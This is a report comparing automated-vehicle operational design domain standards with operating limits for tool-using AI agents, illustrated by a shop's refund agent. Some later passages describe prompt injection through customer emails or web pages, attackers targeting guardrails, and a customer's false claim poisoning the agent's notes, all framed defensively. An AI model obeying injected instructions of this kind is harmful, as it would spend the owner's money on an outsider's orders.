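# Operational design domain standards for automated vehicles as templates for the operating limits of AI agents

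## Operating domains for vehicles and operating envelopes for agents

An operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions for which engineers designed a particular automated driving system, such as the type of road, weather, light and amount of traffic. A robotaxi designed for dry city streets may drive very well on them, but nobody should rely on it on a snowy mountain pass. Since 2018, several bodies have published frameworks and standards for describing ODDs. People who deploy AI agents, programs that read email, change databases and spend money with little supervision, seem to face a similar problem, since they need to state where the agent should work and what it may do there. The vehicle standards are an obvious place to look for a template, but it is unclear how much of them applies outside driving.

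Most later documents repeat the definition of an operational design domain (ODD) from J3016, a vocabulary of driving automation that the engineering association SAE International first issued in 2014. The 2018 version, quoted by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme under SAE (AVSC, 2020), defines an ODD as the "operating conditions" under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include limits on environment, geography or time of day, and requirements that certain traffic or road characteristics be present or absent.

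Under this definition, an ODD belongs to a feature, not to a car. The same car can have one feature for motorway traffic jams and another for parking itself, each with its own domain. An ODD also covers only the conditions the designers intended, so a snowstorm they never planned for is outside the ODD even if the car gets through it. The definition leaves the list of conditions open, so two manufacturers could both follow it and produce descriptions that nobody can compare. Much of the later standards work addresses this problem.

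### Why Levels 3 and 4 need a domain

The joint ISO and SAE International (2021) edition of J3016, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, defines six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, which differ in what the system does and what remains for the human. At Levels 1 and 2 the system helps with steering, speed or both while a driver watches the road. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole "dynamic driving task", which consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, reacting to them, and planning manoeuvres. The standard reserves the term automated driving system (ADS) for hardware and software that can together perform this whole task on a sustained basis. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over when the ADS signals, and the ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds after the signal. At Level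 4 the ADS must operate without relying on that person, bringing the vehicle to a stable stop if necessary.

The driver of a Level 2 vehicle can slow down for fog even if no specification mentions fog. At Level 3, no person has to watch the road, so the ADS itself must detect that it is leaving the conditions it was designed for and request human help. At Level 4, it must also handle the situation without that help. J3016 has two triggers for this response, a system failure and an exit from the ODD, and the second can apply only if someone has defined the ODD's limits.

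A Level 5 system has an unlimited ODD under ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), and AVSC leaves Level 5 out of its document. Features at Levels 1 and 2 can also have ODDs. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, adds in a note that drivers should not be able to switch on such a feature outside its ODD.

### One shuttle, four domains

ISO uses three more terms beside ODD, and people in the industry still mix up the vocabulary. At a seminar in Munich in March 2026, Andreas Richter, who manages ODD work at Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles, said his colleagues across the field are not always clear about what they mean by "ODD" and "service area" (Iggulden, 2026, *Interoperability and cross‑domain collaboration take center stage at ASAM's Technical Seminar 2026*). For example, a city council might want a driverless shuttle between the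 railway station and the hospital.

A manufacturer designs a Level 4 shuttle for local roads, speeds up to 30 km/h, daylight and light rain, which ISO defines as less than 2.5 mm an hour. These conditions make up the shuttle's operational design domain (ODD), which is a property of the product and stays the same whichever city buys it.

The route has a tram crossing, downpours in autumn, and a hospital at the far end whose visiting hours run past dark in winter. These conditions are part of what ISO calls the target operational domain (TOD), the conditions that an ADS will have to handle where it is deployed. Several manufacturers might bid for the contract, and all of them would face the same TOD with different ODDs.

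The current operational domain (COD) is the set of conditions around the shuttle at a given moment. These might be 1 mm of rain an hour on Station Road, a delivery van half on the pavement and an hour of daylight left. Operational domain (OD) is the general term for any set of operating conditions, real or artificial, including those on a test track with sprinklers or in a simulated town.

The terms are useful mainly for making two comparisons. Before the shuttle enters service, somebody compares its ODD with the TOD and finds that winter evenings and heavy rain are inside the TOD but outside the ODD. The council can shorten the timetable, or the manufacturer can extend the ODD and do the required testing. During every trip, the ADS compares the COD with the ODD, though in trials a safety operator or dispatcher may do this instead. ISO wants this second comparison to cover upcoming conditions,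 so that there is time to act before the vehicle crosses the boundary. The remaining hour of daylight therefore matters more than how bright the sky is now.

ISO makes two statements about how the operational design domain (ODD) relates to the target operational domain (TOD), and they appear to conflict. It first says that the TOD will often be larger than the ODD. A few lines later, it says that the ODD of any automated driving system operating in a TOD should be expected to contain the whole TOD. The first statement probably describes what tends to happen, and the second what a buyer should demand. ISO ultimately allows either case, but calls for measures to reduce the risk where the TOD is larger.

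ISO also concedes that no practical ODD will cover everything that can turn up in a TOD, so it asks for an objectively defined boundary and for fallback manoeuvres when the vehicle reaches it. This matters to anyone who hopes to borrow the idea, because a domain specification alone does not ensure safety. Some mechanism has to detect the boundary, and the system needs a sensible response when it gets there.

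### What people use an ODD for

ISO treats the ODD as the first step in establishing what an ADS can do, and much of the later work depends on it. Designers need the ODD to determine what the system must handle. For example, a shuttle that never runs after dark can do without expensive night sensors. ISO expects the ODD to grow or shrink during development as engineers learn what the system can manage.

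Testers derive scenarios from the operational design domain (ODD) by adding events and behaviour to its conditions. For example, if an ODD includes wet local roads at dusk, a scenario might add a child who runs out from behind a parked van. ISO asks for tests well inside the ODD, across its boundary and beyond it, including attempts to switch on the automated driving system where it should not activate.

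The results go into a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence can be interpreted only if the conditions are stated. A thousand faultless hours on dry roads are no evidence of safety on ice, and without an operational design domain, readers could not tell which conditions the safety case covered.

In procurement, sources disagree about whether the buyer can specify an ODD. Khastgir gives the example, which ISO later repeated, of a city council that writes an ODD into its specification for a mobility service, while the manufacturer writes one to describe what its product can and cannot do. AVSC regards the ODD as part of the product's overall design, which outsiders can specify only through legal limits, such as an ordinance against driverless operation in certain zones at certain times. The disagreement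 is partly about terminology. The council is writing a requirement, which is closer to a TOD, and ISO accepts that a TOD can be read as a requirement on every bidder's ODD.

AVSC also holds that a third party cannot discover a vehicle's complete ODD by testing. If so, regulators, road operators and customers depend on the manufacturer to write the limits down in enough detail.

The last use of an ODD is to inform people. Khastgir and ISO both use the term "informed safety" to mean that a system's users know its capabilities and limits. AVSC wants a narrative in ordinary prose for the same reason. A vehicle's sensors do not perceive fog or glare as a person does, so the public will otherwise guess wrongly about its limits. Richter, whose company is testing Level 4 vehicles in Hamburg, Munich, Oslo and Austin, told the Munich seminar that people first wanted ODDs for scenario-based testing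 and now also need them to develop, approve and operate vehicles.

### The standards and their dates

Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka (2018) produced an early taxonomy of operating conditions in *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios*, which the US road safety regulator NHTSA published in September 2018. They collected 24 concept features from press releases, technical papers and videos, and grouped them into seven kinds, such as a low-speed Level 4 shuttle. They then arranged the relevant operating conditions in a hierarchy with six top-level categories. Their aim was testing, and elements of the operational design domain (ODD) were one of the four dimensions of their test scenarios. They left the choice of ODD to the developer, and held that the automated driving system should be able to detect whether it is inside its ODD.

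AVSC followed in April 2020 with a lexicon for fleets of Level 4 vehicles. In its four-step method, the developer identifies the road network, characterises the fixed infrastructure, identifies the constraints on operating there, and writes the narrative.

BSI, the British standards body, published PAS 1883 on 31 August 2020. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document produced quickly to meet an immediate industry need. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick was the technical author of PAS 1883, and the UK government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles sponsored it. It set out a vocabulary of attributes, which are properties of the operating conditions that a specification may limit, such as rainfall rate. It arranged these attributes but explicitly left out the format for writing the limits. ISO 34503 supplied a format in August 2023, along with a taxonomy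 that closely follows the British one. Neither document covers basic test procedures for the attributes or requirements for monitoring them.

The British specification largely duplicated the international standard once the latter existed, so BSI issued a new PAS 1883 on 13 March 2025 and withdrew the 2020 text on 25 March. The new version, *Operational design domain* (2025), is a guide to using ISO 34503, with more examples, more on the grammar of ODD statements, and extra attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users. "PAS 1883" is therefore now the name of two rather different documents, and the requirements themselves are in ISO 34503.

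ASAM, an association for technical standards in vehicle development, released OpenODD 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025. ASAM (2025) describes it as a data model with exchange formats, which let one program read an ODD written in another. It can also represent operational domains, TODs and CODs.

| Date | Document | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | NHTSA framework | An early taxonomy, for test design |
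| April 2020 | AVSC lexicon | Common terms and a prose narrative |
| August 2020 | PAS 1883 | A specification of the taxonomy |
| August 2023 | ISO 34503 | An international taxonomy with a definition format |
| March 2025 | PAS 1883, rewritten | Guidance on using ISO 34503 |
| April 2025 | OpenODD 1.0.0 | A data model and exchange formats |

### Agents, tool calls and harnesses

In this report, a software agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools over many steps. The model itself only produces text. Tools are functions, such as a command shell, web browser, or payment interface, that let it take actions like opening a mailbox or moving money.

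The developer gives the model a written list of the available tools, with a name, a short description and the inputs for each one. When the model's next step requires a tool, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format with the tool's name and a value for each input. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, reads the request, runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then produces either another tool call or a final answer, and the loop continues until the task ends or the harness stops it.

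Builders can limit an agent through its harness because the agent's effects on the world pass through it, as long as they have left no other route. A command shell opens many such routes. A few lines of code in the harness can refuse a call before anything happens, even if the model isn't following its instructions, whereas a limit that exists only in those instructions depends on the model following them.

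An online shop might use an agent with four tools, for reading customer emails, looking up orders, issuing refunds and sending replies. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked. The agent handles this in four tool calls without human involvement. It reads her email, looks up the order and finds that the kettle cost £35 and arrived six days ago, refunds the £35, and writes back to tell her.

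The shop's owner might let the agent refund up to £100, only for orders delivered in the past 30 days and only to the card that paid, and let it reply only to the address on the order. These limits are part of the agent's operating envelope, the conditions and actions within which she intends it to work. The TOD roughly corresponds to the mail the shop actually gets, including reports of cracked kettles, solicitors' letters, complaints in languages nobody at the shop reads, and refund requests from people who never bought anything. The COD roughly corresponds to the email now open, the order record, and the total the agent has paid out so far today.

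The parallel is imperfect. An ODD mostly describes surroundings, because the task is always driving, and J3016 excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel from the dynamic driving task. The refund agent chooses at every step which tool to use and what to use it on, so its envelope has to cover actions at least as much as conditions.

Operating domains and operating envelopes also differ in who writes them. A manufacturer writes the ODD for a system that it designed and tested for those conditions. The shop's owner probably rents a general-purpose model from one company, and perhaps a harness from another, and neither company designed its product for her refunds policy. Her envelope is closer to a permission than to a finding about what the agent can do well, so an agent may stay within it and still make poor decisions.

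### Three tests for each structural choice

Some structural choices in PAS 1883, ISO 34503 and OpenODD do not depend on roads or weather and might be worth copying for an agent like this one. A specification has a few top-level categories with a hierarchy beneath them, and a default covers whatever its author did not mention. Some limits depend on the values of others. Each limit should be measurable, and the whole specification can be machine-readable. Vehicles also need some means of enforcing the limits. Each of these features could suit software well or badly, independently of the rest, so a single verdict on "ODDs for agents" would not be much use.

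The same three tests apply to each choice. One is whether the choice solves a problem for vehicles. Standards committees keep some features only because an earlier document had them, and those are not worth copying.

Using vehicle operating domains as a template for agents also depends on whether software has conditions that can be measured and that have similar effects everywhere. A limit on rainfall works because rain can be measured and because heavy rain impairs cameras in any city. An agent that handles refunds has a few conditions of that kind, such as the amount in pounds or the number of days since delivery. It also has conditions that matter more but can't be measured in this way, such as whether the customer is telling the truth.

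The remaining test is evidence from deployed agents, including incidents, published measurements and the controls in working products. This evidence should outweigh the elegance of the analogy, because a neat parallel can fail when an agent handles a real inbox, and a crude control with no counterpart in vehicles may work. Some of the choices have little such evidence yet, so verdicts on them must stay tentative.

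## What the vehicle taxonomies contain

The vehicle taxonomies list attributes and leave the limits on them to whoever writes the ODD.

Shakeri (2024), in *Operational Design Domains in Automated Vehicles*, shows the difference between an operational domain (OD) and an operational design domain (ODD) with a toy example. Road type can be motorway, regional or rural, and pedestrians can be present or absent. The six possible combinations form the OD. An ODD that allows only motorways without pedestrians contains one of them. In general, if each of n attributes A₁ to Aₙ has a set of possible values D(Aᵢ), the OD is the product D(A₁) × D(A₂) × … × D(Aₙ), and an ODD is a subset of it.

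*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) argues that "ODD taxonomy" is a misnomer for both ISO 34503 and PAS 1883. Shakeri's reason is that an ODD belongs to one particular vehicle system, while the standards list what can vary in the world around any vehicle. The objection seems correct, though it makes little difference to how people use the lists.

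His real-world example is Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz. The driver can activate it only on a German motorway with at least two lanes, visible lane markings and no tunnel, in heavy traffic and at no more than 60 km/h. The system asks the driver to take over in heavy rain, a snowstorm or heavy fog, or at a construction site. In ISO's three groups, the lanes, markings, tunnel and construction site are scenery elements. The rain, snow and fog are environmental conditions, and the other traffic and the car's own speed are dynamic elements.

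### Scenery elements

ISO divides scenery into zones, drivable area, junctions, special structures, basic road structures and temporary structures.

A zone is an area where the driving rules or conditions differ from the usual ones. It can be a geofence (a boundary drawn on a map), a whole region or state, or a place of a certain type. The types include ports, freight distribution centres, fixed zones such as school zones and parking lots, dynamic zones such as mobile roadworks, and interference zones, where tall buildings, overhead wires or dense foliage can disrupt signals. An ODD that names a zone includes everything inside it unless the author excludes something.

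The drivable area has by far the longest list of entries. Khastgir chose that term over "road" because many low-speed shuttles run on footpaths or in spaces shared with pedestrians. ISO describes the drivable area by its type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface. The types range from motorways to local roads, parking spaces and shared spaces. ISO describes geometry from above, as straight or curved; along the road's length, as climbing, falling or level; and across its width, by whether it has a divided carriageway, a pavement or barriers. The lane entries cover dimensions, markings, direction of travel and type, such as bus lane or tram lane.

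Khastgir separates the road surface's material from its damage and from whatever lies on top of it. The material can be loose like gravel, segmented like cobblestones, or uniform like asphalt. The damage can be cracks, potholes, ruts or swells. The top layer can be ice, snow, flooding, standing water, leaves or oil, and the list also includes mirages because light reflected off a hot road can affect a sensor.

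Junctions are either roundabouts or intersections. There are five kinds of roundabout, from mini to double, each with or without signals, and five kinds of intersection, including T-junctions and crossroads. A manufacturer whose shuttle can handle crossroads but not roundabouts needs this much detail to specify that limit. Special structures include bridges, tunnels, toll plazas and rail crossings. Basic structures are buildings, street lights, street furniture such as bollards, and vegetation. Temporary structures include detours and roadworks.

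### Environmental conditions

The second group contains weather, particulates, illumination and connectivity. Under weather, ISO lists air temperature, wind, rainfall and snowfall. Khastgir offers optional named bands for some of these. Wind has thirteen, from calm to hurricane force, and rain has five, from light rain to a cloudburst. He also warns developers to consider combinations, such as heavy rain with a strong breeze, which the separate entries do not capture.

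Particulates are fine solids or droplets suspended in the air: fog, smoke, dust, volcanic ash and, near the coast, marine particles. They have their own heading because they obscure a sensor's view even without rain or snow.

Illumination includes day and night, the sun's height, whether the sun is in front of, behind or beside the vehicle, cloud cover, and artificial light such as the headlights of oncoming cars. Light can make objects easier for a camera to see, but it can also interfere through glare and fast-changing shadows.

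Connectivity means communication with other vehicles or with roadside infrastructure, and positioning by satellite systems such as GPS. Khastgir requires an ODD to classify connectivity only where the ADS needs a connection to drive safely. The ODD for a vehicle that navigates with its own sensors could leave it out.

### Dynamic elements

The third group contains traffic agents and the subject vehicle, which is the automated vehicle itself. ISO defines a traffic agent as anyone who uses a road, a pavement or the space beside them. Khastgir describes traffic by its density, volume and flow rate, by the types of agent in it, and by the presence of special vehicles such as ambulances. The agent types must include animals and vulnerable road users, such as cyclists and pedestrians, who are easier to injure than someone in a car.

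Khastgir's list makes the subject vehicle's speed a compulsory attribute. Authors may add predefined routes, or abilities such as changing lanes and turning right. He thinks these are useful for describing a reduced mode of operation after a fault or in bad weather.

Speed is an unusual operating condition because, unlike rain, it is under the ADS's control, and the ADS can slow down to get back inside its ODD. A limit on the vehicle's own speed is therefore a rule about behaviour. The posted speed limit is a property of the road, so it belongs to scenery. People easily confuse the two. AVSC gives two sample descriptions of what looks like the same robotaxi service in downtown Detroit. The first caps the operating speed at 35 mph, and the second admits streets with a speed *limit* of 35 mph or less. A car driving at 35 mph on a road with a higher limit would comply with the first but not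 the second.

### The fixed-or-movable rule and its hard cases

ISO treats an element as scenery if its location is fixed, and as dynamic if it can move. The intended meaning is clear enough, although the standard describes scenery as fixed relative to the "ego vehicle", meaning the automated vehicle, and a lamp post is not fixed relative to a moving car.

An element can change state and still count as scenery if its location stays the same. The definition of scenery in ISO's 2022 draft covered only "non-movable elements", without further explanation. The published standard added a note that such elements need not be static, with traffic lights and movable bridges as examples. A road whose direction of traffic depends on the time of day is also scenery.

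Khastgir requires traffic to include parked and stationary vehicles, so the classification depends on whether something can move, even if it is currently still. This is sensible for driving because a parked car may pull out without warning.

*Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2020) defines the static environment differently, as whatever does not change during the scenario. A car that stays parked throughout would therefore be static, and a light that turns red would arguably be dynamic, the reverse of how the standards classify them. Changing weather also counts as dynamic. According to the paper, the classification will not always be obvious, but the main thing is to describe every relevant element as one or the other. That is probably good enough for one manufacturer's test programme, but a regulator would find it harder to compare ODDs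 from two manufacturers, because one might list parked cars as static and the other as dynamic.

Connectivity fits the scheme worst. Khastgir defined environmental conditions as weather and other atmospheric conditions, then listed connectivity among them, although a mobile phone signal is not an atmospheric condition. ISO fixed the definition by adding connectivity in brackets, along with any other condition of the environment that is not scenery. Neither document explains the choice. A plausible defence is that signal strength, like fog, varies with place and time, has no sharp edges and can affect the whole vehicle at once. But interference zones, where buildings or trees block the signal, are listed under scenery, so a developer whose shuttle loses its GPS position between two towers could record the problem under either heading.

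Snow is similarly split between categories, with falling snow classed as an environmental condition and lying snow as a property of the drivable surface. Khastgir even puts refuse collection among temporary road structures, though a bin lorry moves along the street as it works.

### Equal importance

Khastgir and ISO both state that all attributes are equally important, but neither gives a reason. This seems odd because another note in the same clause of the British text calls environmental conditions one of the biggest challenges to deployment.

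Shakeri writes an operational design domain (ODD) specification as a series of conditions joined by "and", so breaking any one of them puts the vehicle outside its ODD. If the road is too icy, calm weather doesn't make up for it. A limit on wind therefore counts as much as a limit on ice in determining whether the vehicle is within its ODD.

The attributes in the ISO taxonomy do not all carry the same risk. Thorn and colleagues cite US figures showing that about 1.3 million of some 5.7 million crashes a year happen in bad weather or on wet, snowy or icy roads, and about 38,700 happen in fog. These are crashes of ordinary cars, and an ADS may have different weaknesses, but its risk should still vary between attributes. To choose what to test, Thorn and colleagues ranked driving situations by how often they arise and how severe the result of a wrong response would be. The ISO taxonomy has no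 such ranking, so readers can't tell from a finished ODD which limits matter most.

### What changed between PAS 1883:2020 and ISO 34503

The two taxonomies share the same three groups and most of their entries. They differ more in how strictly they require the entries below the top level. Khastgir mostly writes that an attribute "shall" be classified into the listed parts, which in a standard marks a requirement. ISO requires the three groups, but below them it mostly writes that attributes "should at least" be classified in a certain way, which is a recommendation that leaves room for additions. Users may also insert new layers between a parent attribute and its children. Anyone who adds an attribute must put it in the right group and justify it.

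Some entries changed because an international standard has to cover roads outside Britain. Khastgir describes A-roads and B-roads. ISO drops those names, adds "highways or interstates" beside motorways, and requires authors to define each road type they use, so readers can map local names onto the common list. It adds ports, freight distribution centres and industrial zones, which suggests that the committee had goods vehicles in mind as well as passenger shuttles. It also lets authors classify signs by the language of their text. ISO gives air temperature its own entry under weather, while the British specification mentions it only in a note about optional extras.

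BSI's 2025 guide, *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, describes traffic agents in more detail, with extra attributes for motor vehicles and vulnerable road users. A manufacturer might need these attributes if its sensors recognise pedestrians reliably but have trouble with, say, mobility scooters.

The guide also gives detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain in space and time. Khastgir had already explained why a number alone is ambiguous. Rainfall can change within seconds and over tens of metres, so a one-minute average at a rain gauge may differ a lot from the average over a square on a rainfall radar. The 2020 text therefore requires the author to state the period and area over which a rainfall limit is averaged. For wind, it requires an average over a stated period and a separate value for gusts.

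### How NHTSA and AVSC group the same things

The taxonomy in Thorn and colleagues' report for NHTSA has six top-level categories: physical infrastructure, operational constraints, objects, environmental conditions, connectivity and zones. "Objects" are things that an ADS must detect and respond to, so traffic signals are in the same category as pedestrians, deer and stray shopping trolleys. The amount of traffic comes under operational constraints, as do speed limits. Thorn and colleagues called the taxonomy descriptive rather than normative and expected that others might group the elements differently.

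AVSC did so two years later, with seven groups: weather, road surface conditions, roadway infrastructure, operational constraints, road users, non-static roadside objects and connectivity. The "non-static roadside objects" group is meant to cover things that don't fit well into a strict division between fixed and movable. AVSC's example is the dustbin, which regularly appears at the kerb, never in quite the same place, but doesn't move around like an animal.

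| Item | Thorn and colleagues | AVSC | Khastgir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | Objects | Roadway infrastructure | Scenery |
| Parked cars | Objects | Roadway infrastructure | Dynamic elements |
| Ice on the road | Environmental conditions | Road surface conditions | Scenery |
| Heavy traffic | Operational constraints | Operational constraints | Dynamic elements |
| School zone | Zones | Operational constraints | Scenery |
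| Mobile phone signal | Connectivity | Connectivity | Environmental conditions |

The documents largely agree about what to list and disagree mainly about which headings to use. For example, AVSC lists six layouts of on-street parking, such as parallel parking on both sides, as features of a street, while Khastgir counts individual parked vehicles as traffic.

AVSC's method starts from a map of particular streets because planners apply road-type labels such as "arterial" and "collector" subjectively and inconsistently. A developer with a mapped route can look up the tightest bend and the narrowest lane, and so has less need for general terms for road types. The method suits a robotaxi fleet in one city better than a motorway feature like Drive Pilot, which buyers may use anywhere on the motorway network.

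Later authors have not agreed on one grouping either. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a taxonomy by Mendiboure and colleagues, who compared the earlier ones and merged them, again into six categories. Their taxonomy separates physical infrastructure from scenery and has one category for digital infrastructure and another for the vehicle's capabilities.

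### Operational design conditions

An operational design domain defined mainly by conditions outside the vehicle may not account for changes in the vehicle's own capabilities. A shuttle may be on the right street in the right weather and still be unfit to drive because mud covers a camera. Thorn and colleagues (2018) list a leaf over a sensor and bird droppings on a windscreen among the events that developers need to take into account.

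Annex A of the ISO standard covers factors beyond the ODD that constrain an ADS. It uses the term operational design conditions (ODC) for the conditions in the ODD together with aspects internal to the vehicle. The annex is informative, so following it is not required for compliance.

The separate name lets the ODD stay the same while the vehicle's condition varies from day to day. Mud on a camera, for example, does not change the conditions that the designers had in mind. The name also matches the distinction in J3016 between a system failure and an exit from the ODD, although both can lead to the same emergency stop. However, it adds another term. Shakeri lists "operational design conditions" among thirteen overlapping expressions from the standards and the research literature, and argues that having so many makes the field harder to understand.

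### A complete example: the Capri shuttle

Khastgir ends PAS 1883:2020 with the ODD of a real trial, in which the Capri project ran a shuttle off the public roads at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The ODD comes in two versions, a checklist that covers scenery only and a text that covers all three groups. Together they give these limits:

| Attribute | Inside the ODD | Explicitly outside |
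|---|---|---|
| Area type | Shared space | All public roads, including slip roads and parking |
| Geometry | Straight and curved paths, slopes, level ground | None |
| Surface material | Segmented, uniform | Loose |
| Surface damage | Cracks, swells | Potholes, ruts |
| Surface conditions | Wet, mirage, small depths of snow or standing water | Ice, flooding |
| Wind | Up to 15 m/s | None |
| Rainfall | Up to 10 mm/h | None |
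| Snowfall | Light, moderate | None |
| Illumination | Day, night, cloud, artificial light | None |
| Traffic agents | Vulnerable road users, animals, non-motorised agents | None |

Most of the taxonomy does not apply to the shuttle. The checklist marks lanes, signs and edges as "not applicable" because the shuttle shares its space with people on foot. The remaining limits are fairly generous. The wind limit of 15 m/s (54 km/h) falls in the band that the specification calls a near gale, and the rain limit of 10 mm/h counts as heavy rain. Both limits fall partway through their bands, so the project could not have expressed them with the named categories alone. The snow limit does use a named category, moderate snow, which means that snowfall cuts visibility to between 500 metres and 1 km.

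The example also shows that even a careful author can leave gaps. The checklist allows snow and standing water in "small depths only" but gives no figure, and the text version omits even that qualification. The list of traffic agents has no motor vehicles, which suits a park except when a maintenance van enters. The example also omits fog, although the taxonomy has an entry for it.

Some gaps conflict with the specification's own rules. The wind limit has no averaging period or gust value, and the rainfall limit has no period or area, though Khastgir requires all of these. Neither version gives the shuttle's own speed.

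## Whether the three top-level categories fit a software agent

Each of ISO's three groups has a fairly natural counterpart in software. Scenery, such as roads, corresponds to the systems the refund agent works on: the shop's mailbox, order database, payment interface and a folder of files. Environmental conditions, such as weather, correspond to the state of those services at a given moment: latency (how long a system takes to answer), rate limits (how many calls a supplier accepts per minute) and outages. Dynamic elements, such as traffic, correspond to customers, other agents and content that changes. ISO counts the automated vehicle itself as a dynamic element, so the agent's own refunds and replies belong there too.

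The shop's owner has already chosen limits on the amount, the age of the order, the card and the reply address. She might plausibly add the other values in this table.

| Group | Attribute | Inside the envelope | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Systems | Support mailbox, order database, payment interface | Staff mailboxes, supplier accounts |
| Scenery | Payment interface version | The version she tested | Any other version |
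| Scenery | File store | One folder for case notes | All other folders |
| Environmental conditions | Payment response time | Up to 5 seconds | Longer |
| Environmental conditions | Calls left under the rate limit | 10 or more | Fewer than 10 |
| Environmental conditions | Order database | Online and up to date | Offline, or an old copy |
| Dynamic elements | Correspondent | Customer with an order on record | Solicitors, other firms' agents |
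| Dynamic elements | Language of the email | English | Any other |
| Dynamic elements | Age of the order | Delivered in the past 30 days | Older, or not yet delivered |
| Dynamic elements (the agent) | Refund | Up to £100, to the card that paid | Larger, or to another card |
| Dynamic elements (the agent) | Reply | To the address on the order | To any other address |

A developer could work from this table. Nearly all the limits in the Capri shuttle's ODD concern its surroundings, but the limits that do most to protect the shop's money are in the table's last two rows, under a heading that the vehicle standards use mainly for speed.

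The rows on environmental conditions matter because slow services can cost money too. If the payment interface takes too long to respond, the harness may report a failure even though the refund went through. The agent may then issue the refund again, and the customer with the cracked kettle gets £70 instead of £35.

ISO considers weather important because it can affect every function of an ADS, from perception to control. A failure of the shop's internet connection is similar because it stops all four tools at once. A slow payment interface affects only payments, so another reader might treat it as the state of one system and list it under scenery, where ISO puts a bridge that opens for ships.

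### Things that are hard to sort

If the owner also gives the agent a browser to check the courier's tracking page, the page counts as scenery, because it has a fixed address and ISO's rule allows scenery to change state. But calling the page scenery makes it sound more stable than it is, since the courier can rewrite it at any moment. Engineers know the few states of a movable bridge in advance, whereas a web page can contain anything, including text meant to mislead the agent.

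An interface that changes version is even harder to classify, because its name and address can stay the same while the meaning of its inputs changes. The shop's harness might express the £100 limit as 10,000 because the payment company counts in pence. If the company switches to pounds, the same check lets through refunds of up to £10,000. The nearest equivalent on the road would be a country that changed its speed signs from miles to kilometres overnight. Scenery still seems the right heading for the version number, since a developer can record it before launch.

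A customer's email is an object that the agent reads, and it can also contain instructions. Some are ordinary requests, such as asking for a refund on a kettle. Others try to take control of the agent by imitating an order from its owner, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. Some objects on roads also carry instructions. ISO classes traffic lights as regulatory signs, which show what road users must or should do. A car can usually obey a sign because the road authority put it there, whereas anybody can send the shop an email. Classifying objects as "fixed" or "movable" does not capture this difference in authority.

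A file that the agent has just written has a fixed location, but it did not exist a minute ago. The vehicle taxonomies offer little guidance on how to classify such a file, because driving leaves the road largely unchanged.

Farm machinery is a better comparison because cultivating, mowing and harvesting continuously change the field in which the machine works. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a "process" category, which describes each change by a starting attribute, a triggering condition and an end attribute. For example, a stubble field becomes a cultivated field when a cultivator passes over it, and a crop goes from 70 cm to 20 cm when it meets the cutter bar. The paper demonstrates the scheme only on constructed examples.

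The idea transfers well to the refund agent. An order starts as "not refunded", a successful payment call is the trigger, and the order ends as "refunded". If the envelope allows refunds only for orders in the first state, a second £35 refund for the same kettle is outside it, as long as the record updates before the agent tries again.

Two careful readers could file most of these things differently:

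| Item | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Slow payment interface | Environmental: it is service health | Scenery: it is the state of one system |
| Courier's tracking page | Scenery: its address is fixed | Dynamic: the courier can rewrite it during the task |
| New interface version | Scenery: it is the same system in a new state | Environmental: the supplier changed it and it affects every call |
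| Customer's email | Scenery: it is a record in the mailbox | Dynamic: a customer is acting through it |
| Agent's case notes | Scenery: they are files in a known folder | Dynamic: they are the agent's own behaviour |

The vehicle documents also disagree about which category parked cars and traffic lights belong in, but this matters little to developers because a limit on parked cars is the same under either heading. The choice of heading matters equally little to an agent's builders as long as the headings only organise a document. It becomes a problem if someone takes "scenery" to mean "check this once before launch" and applies that rule to the tracking page.

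### What could replace the fixed-or-movable rule

ISO doesn't explain why it separates fixed things from movable ones, but the split is useful because a developer can map the fixed things before a trip, while the vehicle has to sense the movable ones as it drives. ISO's definition of a dynamic element requires the object or actor to be movable "within the DDT timeframe", meaning during the driving task. A half-built office block changes from month to month, but a map of it stays accurate enough for a twenty-minute ride.

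An agent's builder needs the same division between what she can check before launch and what the harness has to check at each step. The closest substitute for "movable" is how quickly something changes. The delivery date of an order will not change during a two-minute task, but its refund status might. However, past stability is poor evidence that something in software will stay the same. Unlike a building, a help page that has stayed the same for three years can change completely in a second. The agent's builder can create some of the scenery herself by requiring one version of an interface, or by copying the refunds policy into a file that nobody can edit during the task.

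A better test is probably who can change each thing, because the owner can often look up the permissions in advance. Only the shop's staff and software can write to the order database, and the payment company controls its own interface. Anyone can email the mailbox, so the agent should treat an email as a claim to check against the order, and no email should be able to change the agent's limits.

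Vehicle standards need this test less because few people tamper with road signs. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts the ODD to agents that defend computer networks and lists three limits of the vehicle analogy. One is the adversarial environment, where attackers may target even the logs and guardrails meant to keep the agent in check. The other two are that harm spreads across many organisations' systems at once and that the agent depends on a long chain of software suppliers.

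Write permissions can also give a false idea of how reliable a file is. Suppose a customer writes that a manager has already approved her £90 refund, and the agent copies this into its case notes. The next day it reads the notes as its own record. Only the agent can write to that folder, but the claim came from the customer. This is why it matters whether the agent itself can change something. A cautious rule would treat a file written by the agent as no more reliable than the least reliable thing the agent read while writing it. The drawback is that most of its notes would become suspect, though the agent could still check them against the order database.

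Felske and colleagues' definitions already partly do this. Scenery is whatever a finite amount of effort can alter, and the environment is weather and other conditions that nobody can change with reasonable effort. The definitions don't specify whose effort counts. This hardly matters on a farm, but it matters a lot for the shop, because the payment company can change its rate limit in an afternoon and the shop's owner cannot change it at all.

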